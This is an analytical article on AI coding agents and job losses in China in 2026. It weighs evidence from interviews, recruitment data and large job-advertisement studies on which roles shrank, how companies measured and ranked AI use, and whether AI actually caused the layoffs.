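If an agent can write and test both halves of the bill-splitting feature, one engineer can describe the whole feature and check the result, so the company has less reason to put three specialists on it. Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum, says in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) that almost anyone with AI tools can now do tasks that used to require special training, particularly in software and multimedia.

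This probably pushes front-end, back-end and testing work towards a single role, but there is little direct evidence that companies are formally merging them. The closest evidence comes from a senior manager at a large financial technology company, who told Reuters' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption* that AI had largely replaced front-end jobs at China's big tech firms. That suggests front-end work is shrinking rather than merging with the other two. On developer forums, programmers complain that using AI has turned them into quality inspectors, so at least some of them are doing more testing than before.

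The boundary between product managers and programmers is also moving. For *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*, Sangdan Baimu and Tang interviewed an intern on a tech company's AI video project. The intern said that product managers there had to learn AI coding tools and add their own changes directly to the shared program, and that people who couldn't code barely met the threshold. This is one person's description of one workplace, though it fits what the tools now make possible.

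A product manager working on the delivery app could move a button without waiting for an engineer, which saves time on small jobs. But engineers then have more to review, because people who may not understand the surrounding code are changing it.

As early as May 2025, Wu Yunsheng, a vice president of Tencent Cloud, told Yicai Global that the company was considering whether it needed to change its structure. Wu said AI assistants clearly made individuals more efficient, but the aim was an efficient organisation. Finishing code in two days instead of five does little for the organisation if the code then waits three days for a reviewer.

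### Ranking staff by tokens

In February 2026 Fang Han, who heads the Beijing internet company Kunlun Tech, told all technical staff, including the chief technology officer, by email that they had to use Codex or Claude Code. Developers' daily token use would count towards their performance review for the first half of the year. In the same email, according to Sun, Fang threatened employees who missed development requirements with "bottom-tier elimination", at a rate of 5% to 20%.

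Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance relied more on encouragement, such as training, token subsidies and awards for employees who set an example. But individual managers could be stricter than official policy. A data engineer at one Chinese tech giant told Reuters that his manager had started ranking employees by token use in March and planned to link the ranking to performance reviews and promotion prospects. The engineer objected to the compulsion and thought people should not use AI for its own sake. He also felt he was getting closer to being replaced.

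Managers can easily collect this kind of data. *Research Efficiency Metrics*, a page in Tencent Cloud's CodeBuddy manual, describes a company-wide dashboard and a separate view with data on each employee, which it recommends for "detailed evaluation".

Counting tokens might be a sensible way to get reluctant staff to try an agent during its first few months. A manager who has just paid for the tools can see which employees are not using them, without having to judge whose project was harder.

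Token use works much less well as a measure of performance. Reuters pointed out that it does not translate directly into productivity or show the quality of the work. For example, one engineer might describe a task clearly and have the agent finish it in ten calls. Another might give a vague instruction for the same task, and the agent might make 60 calls and produce something that doesn't work. If each call uses a similar amount of text, the second engineer uses six times as many tokens and ranks higher.

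Measuring work by token count can penalise better technology. When Tencent cut the tokens in its agent's first call by 90%, a team doing the same work would have seen its count fall. Employees who know the count affects their promotion can also raise it at will, for instance by asking an agent to reread a large program overnight.

Some engineers try to use more tokens even when their managers don't rank them by usage. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, said on a podcast that he became anxious when he had unused tokens left in a subscription, and that engineers in Silicon Valley had begun to treat their token usage as a performance target.

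### Writing the job down for an agent

A general-purpose agent may be able to write a sales report, but it lacks details about the particular company, such as the finance department's preference for listing refunds on a separate line or a regional office's habit of always sending its numbers late. Someone can put this information in a skill file, which the agent reads when the task comes up. Anthropic launched a standard format for such files in October 2025, according to City News Service's *The employee quit but her AI clone didn't*.

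Chinese office workers call it "distillation" when a company turns someone's documents, chats and methods into a skill file. The term comes from machine learning, where it means training one AI model on the output of another. A skill file requires no training, since it is simply text that an existing model reads. This makes it cheap, and an employee can write one in an afternoon. (The best-known tool for distilling colleagues, colleague.skill, appeared in late March 2026.)

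An AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) describes larger projects in four steps. A company collects data such as messages, keystrokes and mouse movements, cleans it, trains a model on it, and then uses the model under human supervision. This process could capture habits that employees would never think to write down, but it costs much more than a text file and involves recording people while they work.

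Some employers have made documentation compulsory. Liu, a 26-year-old contractor at a large internet firm in Hangzhou, told Reuters that the company had ordered staff to use AI tools including OpenClaw, and had quietly begun dismissing contractors in March. She believed OpenClaw could completely take over most people's tasks, and said the company could basically fire someone once they had written all their workflows into it. She did not know how many contractors had been dismissed, so her account is stronger evidence that the company gave the order than of what resulted from it.

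Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports that companies around the world now rank workers by how many AI skills they have, and that some routinely require employees to submit them. Counting skills has the same weakness as counting tokens, because employees can inflate their count by splitting one useful procedure into ten trivial ones. The practice also puts conscientious employees in an awkward position, because those who write the most detailed weekly reports give the company the best material for replacing them.

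Wu Qiong (a pseudonym) was a data analyst at a web development firm that had moved into AI a year earlier. She tracked clients' token use and modelled profit margins. Much of this was repetitive reporting, which she used AI to automate at her boss's request. Once she had set up the logic, the system ran unattended. In April 2026 the firm closed her entire 50-person department, Sangdan Baimu and Tang report.

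The analyst probably lost her job mainly because the firm's AI business was losing money, not because she had automated her reports. Token costs were rising while clients' budgets were fixed, and by her estimate the firm laid off more than 60% of its staff. It is unlikely to have closed a 50-person department because of one analyst's automated reports. But the automation did allow the firm to keep producing them without her.

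Luo, Tang and Han's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* describes firms that also try to capture what is harder to write down, such as how workers make decisions and communicate. In its opening example, Li Yao, a former video editor, discovered almost a year after resigning that her old employer was still using an AI copy of her voice in new productions. A voice is easy to record, so her case doesn't show that the company could also have kept her judgement as an editor.

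### Can 50 programmers do the work of 5,000?

The August IANS report includes claims that one engineer directing hundreds of AI systems can finish a month-long project in a week, that one agent can replace the work of 100 people, and that 50 programmers now equal 5,000 because each directs hundreds of AI systems.

These claims contradict each other. Finishing a month's work in a week is about a fourfold gain, if the project would have occupied one engineer for the month, while 50 programmers doing the work of 5,000 is a hundredfold gain. If each programmer directed 200 agents and each agent did the work of 100 people, 50 programmers would match a workforce of a million. For them to match 5,000 people, each agent would have to do the work of half a person.

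A hundredfold gain would also leave very little time for human attention. A request that used to take an engineer a 40-hour week would have to take 24 minutes, including understanding what the customer wants, checking the result and fixing anything that went wrong.

In Liu Hao's experience, big gains in coding shrank by the time a feature was ready. He told Sun that AI had finished in two hours what used to take seven days of development, which is 28 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. But he also said he could deliver a two-week requirement in two days, which is only five times as fast.

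Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For example, if coding takes up 60% of a project and AI makes it 28 times as fast, the whole project goes about 2.4 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before. To make the project 100 times as fast, AI would have to take over more than 99% of the work.

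Running agents in parallel helps because an engineer can check one agent's code while another writes. But the engineer's attention then limits how much work gets done. Zhou Mo (also a pseudonym), who leads a three-person team at a short-video company, kept more than ten chat windows open at once and concluded that the AIs were all waiting for him.

A hundredfold gain is plausible in at least one documented project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished the job in 11 days. To match that without AI, 100 programmers would each have to translate about 490 lines a day and get all the code to work together, and most teams would be slower.

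The IANS figure is not absurd for translating an existing program, which suits agents unusually well. The old version defines what the new one should do, and an agent can compare the two to find mistakes. Nobody has to ask customers what they want or argue about the design. Most of a product team's work at Tencent or Meituan lacks these advantages.

Sun collects several measurements for ordinary teams. The AI code review company Greptile reported in January 2026 that developers' monthly commits had risen by 76% in a year. In data from Google, Anthropic and others, AI cut the time developers took to submit a pull request, a set of changes ready for review, by at least 30%. Teams with AI-assisted workflows shortened the full cycle for a pull request by 48% to 58%. These numbers have problems too, since commits can be small, faster review does not necessarily make a better product, and several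 of the companies sell AI tools.

Even taken at face value, these gains fall far short of letting 50 programmers do the work of 5,000. With Tencent's 25% increase in completed requests, 50 programmers would do the work of about 63. With the rise in commits, they would do the work of 88. If the largest cut in pull request time translated fully into extra output, a generous assumption, they would do the work of about 119. Most of this evidence comes from 2025 or early 2026, and agents have improved a lot since, so the best teams are probably well ahead of these figures.

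Firms that replace people because they assume a much larger gain can quickly run into problems. Yang Ru (a pseudonym), who handles publicity for a music distributor, used to deal with outsourced workers who sorted songs for streaming platforms. The platforms dismissed them, believing AI could do the job, and the remaining full-time staff ended up doing the work. Yang told Sangdan Baimu and Tang that questions that once took five minutes to answer now take half a day.

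## Which jobs were cut, and which were in demand?

The evidence of job losses in 2026 is strongest for outsourced staff, designers, editors and customer service workers. It is less clear for programmers. Some companies dismissed them, but advertisements for software engineers on the recruitment platform Boss Zhipin rose 10.9% in the first four months of the year, according to Caixin's *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026).

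These kinds of evidence measure different things. A company can count its own dismissals, but it has reasons to understate the number. Recruitment platforms count vacancies, which can fall by 20% without anyone losing a job. A named worker can vouch for only one workplace. Anonymous sources may know just as much, but readers can't check who they are, and a rumour may have no source at all.

| Group | What the evidence is | Strength |
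|---|---|---|
| Outsourced workers | Interviews with several workers (Reuters, Caixin) | Strong that it happened, but no total |
| Designers and editors | Recruitment data and workers' accounts (Sangdan Baimu and Tang) | Fairly strong |
| Customer service | Recruitment data (Sangdan Baimu and Tang) | Fairly strong for hiring, weak for dismissals |
| Mid-level coders | One named worker (Chan and Fu) | Good for one company |
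| Front-end developers, marketing staff | One anonymous manager (Reuters) | Weak |
| Product managers | A rumour that the company denied (Chen) | Weak |
| Senior "P8" engineers | An unnamed commentator (Asia Times) | Very weak |
| Testers | Inference from what agents can do | Very weak |

### Programmers, testers and "P8" engineers

Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that his boss had asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. Two weeks later the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. Fei had doubted that AI could program perfectly, but his bosses thought it was close enough. He now believes that mid-level coders can be replaced in most cases. His account of the layoff seems credible, but it covers one unnamed employer, and some of the 160 may not have been programmers.

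An anonymous fintech manager made a much broader claim to Reuters, that AI had largely replaced front-end jobs at the big tech firms. The manager may know one company well, but probably not all of them. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Boss Zhipin figures, which show an overall rise of 10.9% in software vacancies. If front-end work made up 20% of those vacancies and then halved, vacancies for all other programmers would have had to grow by about 26% to produce that rise. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable boom. It seems more likely that front-end hiring fell at some firms and that the manager overstated the extent of the change.

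There is even less evidence about testers. They have probably lost jobs, because agents can now do some of their work and many of them are outsourced, but no company or recruitment platform has given a figure. In the closest documented case, music platforms dismissed contractors who checked and sorted material, and full-time staff took over the work.

An unnamed commentator quoted by Asia Times described "P8" engineers as a main target for layoffs at Tencent, because AI tools reduce the need for senior planning and coordination. These are veteran specialists with base salaries of 750,000 to more than 1.18 million yuan a year, about the cost of three AI engineers. There are good reasons to doubt this account. P8 is best known as a grade at Alibaba, and Tencent numbers its grades differently. The comparison also implies that an AI engineer costs only about 250,000 to 390,000 yuan, which seems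 low for people in such high demand. A company trying to save money has a motive to cut its most expensive coordinators, but that is not evidence that Tencent did so.

### The Meituan rumour

In late May 2026, screenshots of chat messages spread on Chinese social media with the claim that Meituan would cut up to half of its product roles by the end of June and make deep cuts in other departments. Meituan quickly denied it, Chen reported. When a friend asked one employee whether he had survived the latest round, he said he didn't know whether he would be next.

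Meituan said on 10 July that it had laid off fewer than 2,000 people in two months, according to Caixin's *Meituan Cuts Jobs After Costly Instant-Retail Price War* (2026). That is less than 1.8% of the 112,123 employees it had in 2025. But several employees told Caixin that the cuts, which began in early May, were the company's largest in recent years.

*美团回应大比例裁员* (2026), from 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), helps to explain the difference. Departments in Meituan's core businesses lost people, including group-buying deals and instant shopping. One employee's team, in a less central business, lost 20% of its members, and another 60% moved to other departments. That left the team without 80% of its original members, but the company would count only a quarter of those departures as layoffs. A screenshot from such a team could make total layoffs seem much higher than they were, even if nobody lied.

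The July figure does not refute the rumour on its own, because it covers the whole company and the rumour was mainly about product roles. If 3% of Meituan's employees had such roles, that would be about 3,400 people, and cutting half of them would mean 1,700 job losses. A total of under 2,000 would then leave only about 300 for the other departments where employees reported cuts. If the product division was even slightly bigger, half of it would exceed 2,000. The rumour was almost certainly wrong about the scale, unless Meituan's own count is far too low.

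That count may be somewhat low. Chinese reports of the statement refer to employees who had "actually left", which would exclude anyone still working out their notice. The count probably excludes outsourced workers too. But the company would have to be leaving out a great many people for the rumour to be right.

The rumour was right, though, that Meituan was making serious cuts, which had been going on for weeks when the screenshots appeared. An outsider who relied only on the May denial would also have got the wrong impression. The most reliable account combines the company's figure for the size of the cuts with employees' descriptions of where they were made.

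A smaller case at Tencent followed the same course. In early March, social media users alleged that its TiMi game studio would lay off several hundred people. A source close to the studio said slightly over 100 employees were affected, according to TechNode's *Tencent’s TiMi denies reports of mass layoffs* (2026). They had two months to find another job inside the company, and TiMi had more than 500 vacancies. Those who chose to leave would get "N+1", one month's pay for each year of service plus an extra month. The source is anonymous, so this account deserves less weight than Meituan's statement, but it is much more specific than the rumour.

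### Designers, editors and customer service

The recruitment platform Zhaopin recorded some of its steepest falls in demand for office jobs outside programming. In the first quarter of 2026, demand was 29% lower than a year earlier for editors, 23% lower for customer service and 21% lower for visual design, Sangdan Baimu and Tang report.

Individual accounts fit these figures. Li Meng (a pseudonym), a 35-year-old visual designer, lost her job at an internet healthcare company after eight years. She found that employers now wanted one person to do visual design, video editing, social media and AI image generation. Combining roles could reduce vacancies even if the amount of design work stayed the same, since a company that used to advertise for a designer and a video editor might now advertise for one person to do both.

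Scriptwriters and film production staff also lost jobs. Wang Zhicheng, a 32-year-old scriptwriter, told Chan and Fu that his employer's parent company had laid off about half of its 13 scriptwriters. He then resigned and set up on his own. Ayase, a 22-year-old producer who lost her job in February at a studio making micro dramas (very short series for mobile phones), told Reuters that her department had previously employed 30 to 40 people. Production groups there shrank to about 10 people each, with only two left to film live action. According to Chinese media reports cited by Chan and Fu, the number of live-action short series fell by about 75% in the first quarter.

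Learning the new tools did not always protect workers. Xia Xue (also a pseudonym) had already moved into AI video editing when her micro-drama company switched from live action and closed its Beijing operations team. The company still laid her off, because AI had made the editing easy enough for cheaper, less experienced people to do.

The evidence for customer service is mostly about hiring. Asia Times quotes a columnist with the pen name Little Q, who wrote that AI had replaced about half of the customer service staff at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. He gave no source. The 23% fall in vacancies on Zhaopin makes some decline at Taobao more believable, but it covers many employers over one year, so it can't show that Taobao cut half its customer service staff.

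### How quiet layoffs work

A company that wants to cut staff without announcing it can usually start with contractors. Nine workers in tech, entertainment and advertising told Reuters about small-scale cuts, which firms used to save on labour without drawing the government's attention. The Hangzhou internet firm where Liu worked, for example, dismissed contractors and hired fewer graduates.

An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division said that AI-driven reductions had begun in parts of the company and would probably continue through gradual cuts and by not replacing people who leave. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. Its total headcount rose by almost 4,000 in the first half of 2026, so the reductions the engineer described are not visible in its accounts.

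A hypothetical department has 70 employees and 30 outsourced workers. In a normal year, ten employees leave and the firm hires ten graduates, so the headcount stays at 70. This year, ten employees leave as usual, but the firm hires only four graduates and ends its contract for 15 of the outsourced workers. The number of people doing the work falls by 21%, from 100 to 79. The reported headcount falls by only 9%, from 70 to 64, and the firm can truthfully say that it has not dismissed any employees. If another department hires six people in the meantime, the company's reported headcount does not change.

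Like Li Qing at Alibaba, the 15 outsourced workers may then face what Caixin calls "soft dismissal", in which the agency keeps workers on minimal pay without a project. Those who resign generally lose their severance.

An agency can spend less by keeping a worker on standby until they quit than by paying severance. Suppose a tester has worked for an agency for three years and normally earns 12,000 yuan a month, but gets 3,000 on standby. Severance would cost the agency about 36,000 yuan. Standby costs it 3,000 a month plus social insurance, so the agency saves money unless the tester stays for most of a year. The tester loses 9,000 yuan a month, which equals the full severance after four months. Severance is also based on average pay over the previous 12 months, so it shrinks the longer the tester waits.

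Soft dismissal was already happening in 2025, before OpenClaw, and firms can use it without AI. According to an AI-generated digest of the Caixin article, many people still prefer an outsourced position at a top tech firm as a way into the industry. Li Qiang, a vice president of Zhaopin, expects such arrangements to spread. He told Sangdan Baimu and Tang that companies might eventually keep only 40% of their core staff as full-time employees and rely more on flexible labour.

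### Over 35 and just out of university

Layoffs at the big tech firms disproportionately affected people over 35, according to Xu and Zhang. Wu Yu (a pseudonym) lost a job at Tencent in 2023 at the age of 45, six months after receiving stock options. A colleague in their fifties left the next year. Tencent had begun signalling in 2022 that the team's average age was too high.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, openly favored younger managers. In September 2024 he wrote to all staff that people born after 1985 should hold most management posts within four years. The oldest of them would then be in their early forties, past 35 but young for a senior manager.

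All of this happened before coding agents were in wide use. IANS's *AI disruption leaves China's software workers facing layoffs, job insecurity* (2026) describes employees in their 30s and 40s as particularly vulnerable as companies reorganise around AI. It cites individual cases but gives no layoff rates by age. A lower-paid colleague with an agent may be able to do much of an older engineer's work, but older engineers' experience probably also makes them better at supervising agents.

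Graduates, by contrast, can lose out without anyone dismissing them. Reuters reported that a record 12.7 million people graduated in 2026 into a market with fewer jobs and falling entry-level pay. Citibank estimated that 13.6% of workers in their 20s were in jobs at high risk from AI, compared with 9.6% of all workers. These estimates are forecasts of risk and don't measure how many jobs were lost.

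Unemployment was already much higher among the young. In October 2025 it was 17.3% for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, 7.2% for those aged 25 to 29 and 3.8% for those aged 30 to 59, according to official figures reported by Asia Times. The figures cover every industry, so they are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. They also don't rule out the curse of 35, because a few hundred thousand unemployed engineers would barely change the rate for everyone aged 30 to 59.

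The entry-level jobs that remain may also require more of applicants. PwC's *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026), which uses over a billion job advertisements from six continents, found that junior roles with high exposure to AI were seven times as likely as those with low exposure to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership and strategic thinking. These "seniorised" junior roles had grown by 35% since 2019, while other entry-level roles declined. These findings are global and China may differ, but if they hold there too, graduates would need to arrive with skills that people used to learn in their first few years at work.

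### Software engineers and AI jobs

Recruitment data show modest growth in software hiring and much faster growth in some AI roles, rather than a collapse in demand for programmers.

| Vacancies in China | Period | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Software engineers | January–April 2026 | +10.9% | Boss Zhipin, in Caixin |
| AI engineers | January–March 2026 | +17% | Zhaopin, in Sangdan Baimu and Tang |
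| AI trainers and other basic data roles | January–March 2026 | +17% | Zhaopin, in Sangdan Baimu and Tang |
| Roles needing large-language-model skills | January–March 2026 | +73% | Zhaopin, in Sangdan Baimu and Tang |
| AI product managers | January–March 2026 | +81% | Zhaopin, in Sangdan Baimu and Tang |
| All roles in the AI industry | January–June 2026 | +10.6% | Zhaopin, in Webull (2026) |
| All roles needing AI skills | 2025 | +32% | PwC |

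The first row matters most for the claim of mass layoffs among programmers. If companies could do the same work with one programmer in a hundred, they would have little reason to advertise for more. Boss Zhipin's operator, Kanzhun, earns its money from recruitment, so it has an interest in reporting good news, but it also has the actual listings. A bigger limitation is that vacancies don't measure hiring. Firms can leave advertisements up for months, or dismiss a mid-level coder and advertise for someone cheaper. The total also combines junior and senior posts, so it could rise even if graduates were doing badly.

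Large percentages can come from small numbers. If there were 1,000 vacancies for AI product managers and 10,000 for visual designers, an 81% rise in the first and a 21% fall in the second would add 810 vacancies and remove 2,100. The most extreme case is a 455% rise in advertisements for jobs related to AI agents in the three weeks after the Spring Festival holiday. The Shanghai government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026), which cites Zhaopin's figures, attributes the rise to the arrival of OpenClaw. It probably started from a small number, since few companies would have been looking for such people a year earlier.

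In the first half of 2026, the number of jobs advertised by AI companies rose by 10.6% from a year before, while the number of AI companies recruiting rose by 24.8%, so the average company advertised about 11% fewer posts. Because these companies also want salespeople, personnel staff and product managers, the 10.6% rise does not measure demand for engineers alone. It also does not show that growth slowed after the first quarter.

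PwC counted 494,000 advertisements requiring AI skills in mainland China in 2025, up from 374,000 in 2024 but still 36% below the 768,000 of 2021. They made up 6.4% of all advertisements in its data, and 10.7% in technology, media and telecoms. Most of the growth in 2025 came from advertisements for jobs that involve using AI, which rose by 50.8%, while those for jobs that involve developing it rose by 15.5%. A marketing post that now asks for experience with chatbots would count towards that growth, even though the company has not added a job.

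PwC also sorted occupations into four groups by how much of their work AI can do. Between 2018 and 2025, job advertisements fell by 47% in the most exposed group and rose by 16% in the least exposed. The timing makes it harder to attribute the decline in the most exposed group to AI replacing workers. PwC links the sharp fall in AI hiring in 2023 to companies switching from expansion to cost-cutting. Between 2024 and 2025, as AI tools became much more capable, advertisements in the most exposed group rose from 4.4 million to 4.6 million, while those in the less exposed groups fell.

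### Pay

Some of the clearest losses are in pay. Li Meng found that monthly salaries for designers had fallen from about 10,000 yuan ($1,472) to between 5,000 and 8,000, for jobs that combined several roles. Employers also wanted projects done in five days instead of ten. Zhu Zijian (a pseudonym), an illustrator, worked faster after he started using AI, but his clients responded by asking for shorter deadlines and lower fees. His income fell, and he eventually lost his job.

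Translators went through this earlier. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that pay in the industry was less than half what it had been years ago. He has found extra work helping to train an AI translation model, which may replace him. Vacancies for translators fell sharply in 2024 and had begun to recover by 2026, according to Li Qiang of Zhaopin, but employers now want people who can also negotiate and look after clients. Vacancies for designers might also recover without salaries returning to their old level.

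Wu Qiong, the data analyst who automated her own reports, took a 30% pay cut to move into traditional manufacturing. People with AI skills had better prospects if they stayed in tech. PwC found that jobs requiring those skills paid 65% more in China's technology, media and telecoms sector in 2025. Part of that premium probably reflects how specialised the jobs are, so learning to use an image generator would be unlikely to raise a designer's pay by 65%. In financial services and government, jobs requiring AI skills paid less than other jobs, apparently because many of them were junior.

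## Was AI the cause of the layoffs?

AI probably caused some of the job losses of 2026, mainly among contractors and in media production. It can't explain the decline that began in 2022, and the best-documented layoffs at large firms, at Baidu and Lenovo in late 2025, are better explained by other causes. Job advertisements suggest that demand for work that AI can do is falling in China, but the researchers with the most data say that a weak economy could have produced the same pattern.

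### Four ways to lose a job to AI

AI can lead to layoffs by doing people's work, by letting fewer people do it, by using up the money for their salaries, or by giving their employer an excuse. Journalists tend to call all of these AI layoffs, but each would leave different evidence.

| How AI costs the job | What would show it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | The work continues with nobody doing it | A data analyst's reports, which ran unattended once she had automated them |
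| Fewer people do the work | Output per person rises, and the company doesn't need the extra output | Micro-drama production groups that shrank to about ten people |
| AI spending squeezes other budgets | Spending on AI rises, and cuts reach teams whose work AI can't do | Departments that must choose between staff and computing power |
| AI is only the stated reason | Revenue fell first, no AI system was ready, or other people took over the work | A dismissal that commenters saw as a way to avoid severance |

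Higher productivity doesn't have to reduce jobs. If AI raises output per person by 18%, roughly Tencent's gain in 2025, a company with the same amount of work needs 15% fewer people. But Tencent had more work to do, and its headcount grew.

Budget pressure can lead to layoffs even among people whose work AI can't do. An executive at a listed Chinese tech company told The Wire China (2026) that each department there now decides whether to spend its money on staff, AI tools or computing power. A department might therefore lay off a tester to pay for more computing power, even if AI can't do the testing.

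Outsiders have trouble telling when an employer is using AI as an excuse for layoffs. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reports that when one employer blamed a dismissal on AI, many users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, thought the company wanted to get out of paying severance. Most employees avoid the tedious arbitration process, so an employer risks little by trying to withhold severance.

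Chinese companies also have reasons to hide AI's role, as the quiet layoffs Reuters described suggest. IANS, however, wrote that companies had announced their cuts as part of a shift to AI. A company's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of whether AI caused its layoffs.

A single layoff can also have several of these causes. AI was doing part of the job of Wu Qiong, the analyst who automated her own reports, and her firm's rising token bill used up money that could have paid her salary.

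### Testimony and timing

Liu, the contractor at a large internet firm in Hangzhou, gave the most specific account of AI leading to dismissals. Within about two months of OpenClaw becoming popular, her employer ordered staff to use the agent and began dismissing contractors.

The order of events is consistent with AI causing the layoffs. But two months is a short time to find out whether an agent can do a contractor's job, and a company short of money would probably also start by dismissing contractors. Comparing teams that adopted OpenClaw at different times would help, because if AI was the cause, dismissals should follow adoption in each team.

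The engineer at Alibaba's cloud division and the manager at a fintech company also described AI-driven cuts. Both are closer to these decisions than an outside analyst, although an engineer rarely sees the budget behind a cut. The Reuters interviews show that people inside these firms attribute cuts to AI, but they don't show how common such cuts are, because Reuters was reporting on layoffs linked to AI.

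AI's role is clearer in entertainment. Ayase, the micro-drama producer, told Reuters that a live-action actor costs thousands of yuan a day, even for a minor role with a few lines. A studio that generates its actors and sets with AI saves those fees and needs fewer people to organise filming. This work disappears because the production method has changed, so the loss is hard to attribute to a general slowdown.

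Shujing He, the Plenum analyst, expects AI to reduce hiring at the big tech firms but thinks they will be cautious about cutting existing staff. If she is right, much of AI's effect would show up in vacancies sooner than in layoffs.

### What job advertisements show

Several researchers have therefore compared advertisements for jobs with high and low "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. If AI is reducing demand for workers, highly exposed jobs should do worse than other jobs in the same economy.

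Caixin's *China vs. Singapore* (2026) compared the two labour markets and argued that AI had acted as a "harsh filter" in China but had been absorbed in Singapore. According to its AI-generated digest, Chinese employers advertised fewer routine white-collar jobs and raised their requirements, while in Singapore employment stayed stable and demand grew for people who could integrate AI into a business.

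The commentary probably draws on a project by Li Jia of Singapore Management University and Zhang Dandan of Peking University. They score each task in an occupation on whether AI can do it, for example 2 if it can and 0 if it can't, then combine the scores to measure the occupation's exposure to AI. Singapore Management University's *Measuring AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that jobs in Singapore were more exposed than jobs in Beijing and Shanghai between 2018 and 2025. If Singapore's labour market was also more stable, exposure alone can't explain China's decline.

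In an earlier study, Zhang analysed more than a million job advertisements on Zhaopin from January 2018 to April 2023 and found that new postings had fallen sharply in occupations exposed to AI, including software development, according to Dao Insights' *Analysis shows AI is reducing job opportunities in China*. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so only the last five months of her data could show any effect from it. The exposed occupations also include many jobs in sales, finance and education, which had other problems in those years.

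A later report by Peking University and Zhaopin covered 2022 to 2024 and again found larger falls in more exposed occupations. Li (2025) gives the exposure scores as 0.89 for editing and translation and 0.68 for a group that includes human resources, finance and legal work.

#### The study of 752.6 million advertisements

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. It covers 752.6 million job advertisements posted on China's five leading recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. Removing duplicates left 116 million different job descriptions.

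The researchers used an AI model to list the tasks in a sample of 2.31 million job descriptions. They merged different wordings of the same task, which left 44,479 tasks, and searched for these in every advertisement. They used another model to score each task from 0 to 1 for how far current AI could speed it up or take it over. Greeting walk-in customers scored 0.20 and data analysis scored 0.75. An occupation's exposure is the average score of the tasks in its advertisements, which is about 0.15 for food delivery riders, 0.49 for accountants and 0.64 for Java developers.

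They then measured how each occupation's share of all postings had changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the first four months of 2026. This part used the two largest platforms and 962 occupations that had at least 1,000 postings in both periods. The fitted line was

ln(*s*₂₀₂₆ / *s*₂₀₂₃) = *a* − 1.33 × *E*

where *s* is the occupation's share of postings, *E* is its exposure and *a* is a constant. An occupation with 0.1 more exposure lost about 12% of its share relative to a less exposed one. If the riders' share had stayed the same, the line would predict a fall of about 48% for Java developers.

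That is a large effect, but it is only an average. The standard error is 0.46, so the slope could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to −2.2. The correlation is −0.25, so exposure accounts for roughly 6% of the variation between occupations. The prediction for Java developers therefore illustrates the slope but is weak evidence of what happened to them.

The pattern is fairly robust. The slope was −1.46 when the researchers compared the first four months of 2024 with the same months of 2026, so seasonal variation doesn't explain the pattern. The slope was even steeper when they counted each distinct description once.

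Chen and colleagues also checked whether employers were removing tasks exposed to AI from the jobs they still advertised, and found that the mix of tasks within each occupation hardly changed. These tasks became less common because employers posted fewer advertisements for the occupations that included them.

This is weak evidence against the idea that AI simply takes over tasks. If AI had taken over bookkeeping, one might expect job ads for accountants to mention bookkeeping less. The result fits better with companies hiring fewer people to do the same mix of work, with or without AI's help. But an employer might still list a task that it expects the new accountant to do with AI.

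Chen and colleagues say they have not identified the cause. Sales work had some of the deepest declines, which would also be expected if customers were spending less. The comparison starts in late 2023, so it doesn't show whether the exposed occupations were already shrinking. It also measures shares, and an occupation's share can fall while its vacancies grow if others grow faster. That is one way to reconcile a falling share with Boss Zhipin's 10.9% rise in software vacancies. AI models did most of the scoring and checking, so errors the models share could go unnoticed.

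#### From a correlation to a "gap"

ShanghaiTech University's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) goes further by estimating the size of AI's effect. It clearly uses the same database, with the same 116 million descriptions, so it does not independently confirm the result. The report treats the least exposed on-site jobs as a control group. By its calculation, demand for exposed jobs was 2.6% below the level implied by the control group in 2024, 30.1% below in 2025 and 16.9% below in early 2026.

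The gap can overstate job losses. If advertisements for exposed jobs fall from 100 to 90 while those for on-site jobs rise from 100 to 120, the gap is 25%, although advertisements for exposed jobs are down only 10%. Attributing the gap to AI also assumes that demand for office staff and on-site workers would otherwise have moved together. A boom in food delivery or a slump in the advertising industry could widen the gap even without AI.

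The 2025 figure looks too high for AI alone to explain. The report estimates that AI could take over at most 35.6% of the work that year, so a 30.1% gap would mean employers had used most of its potential almost at once. The report attributes this to panic, saying that companies in some industries cut more than AI could replace. It seems at least as likely that part of the gap had nothing to do with AI.

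The decline in jobs exposed to AI was steepest for people with one to three years' experience and almost absent for those with five to ten. Among jobs paying more than 12,000 yuan a month, exposed ones gained ground. A general slump would not obviously produce that pattern, although companies also often cut junior hiring first in bad times.

#### Studies that disagree

Other data don't show the same relationship. The Wire China reported in June 2026 that Revelio Labs, a labour market analytics company, had found that Chinese job postings were falling regardless of exposure to AI. PwC found that postings in the most exposed quarter of occupations rose between 2024 and 2025, while postings in the others fell.

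PwC's figures for 2025 add up to about 7.6 million job advertisements, compared with 287 million in Chen and colleagues' data. Both sources cover formal office work better than manual work. The larger study deserves more weight because it covers much more of the market, but a strong effect of AI on hiring ought to appear in more than one database.

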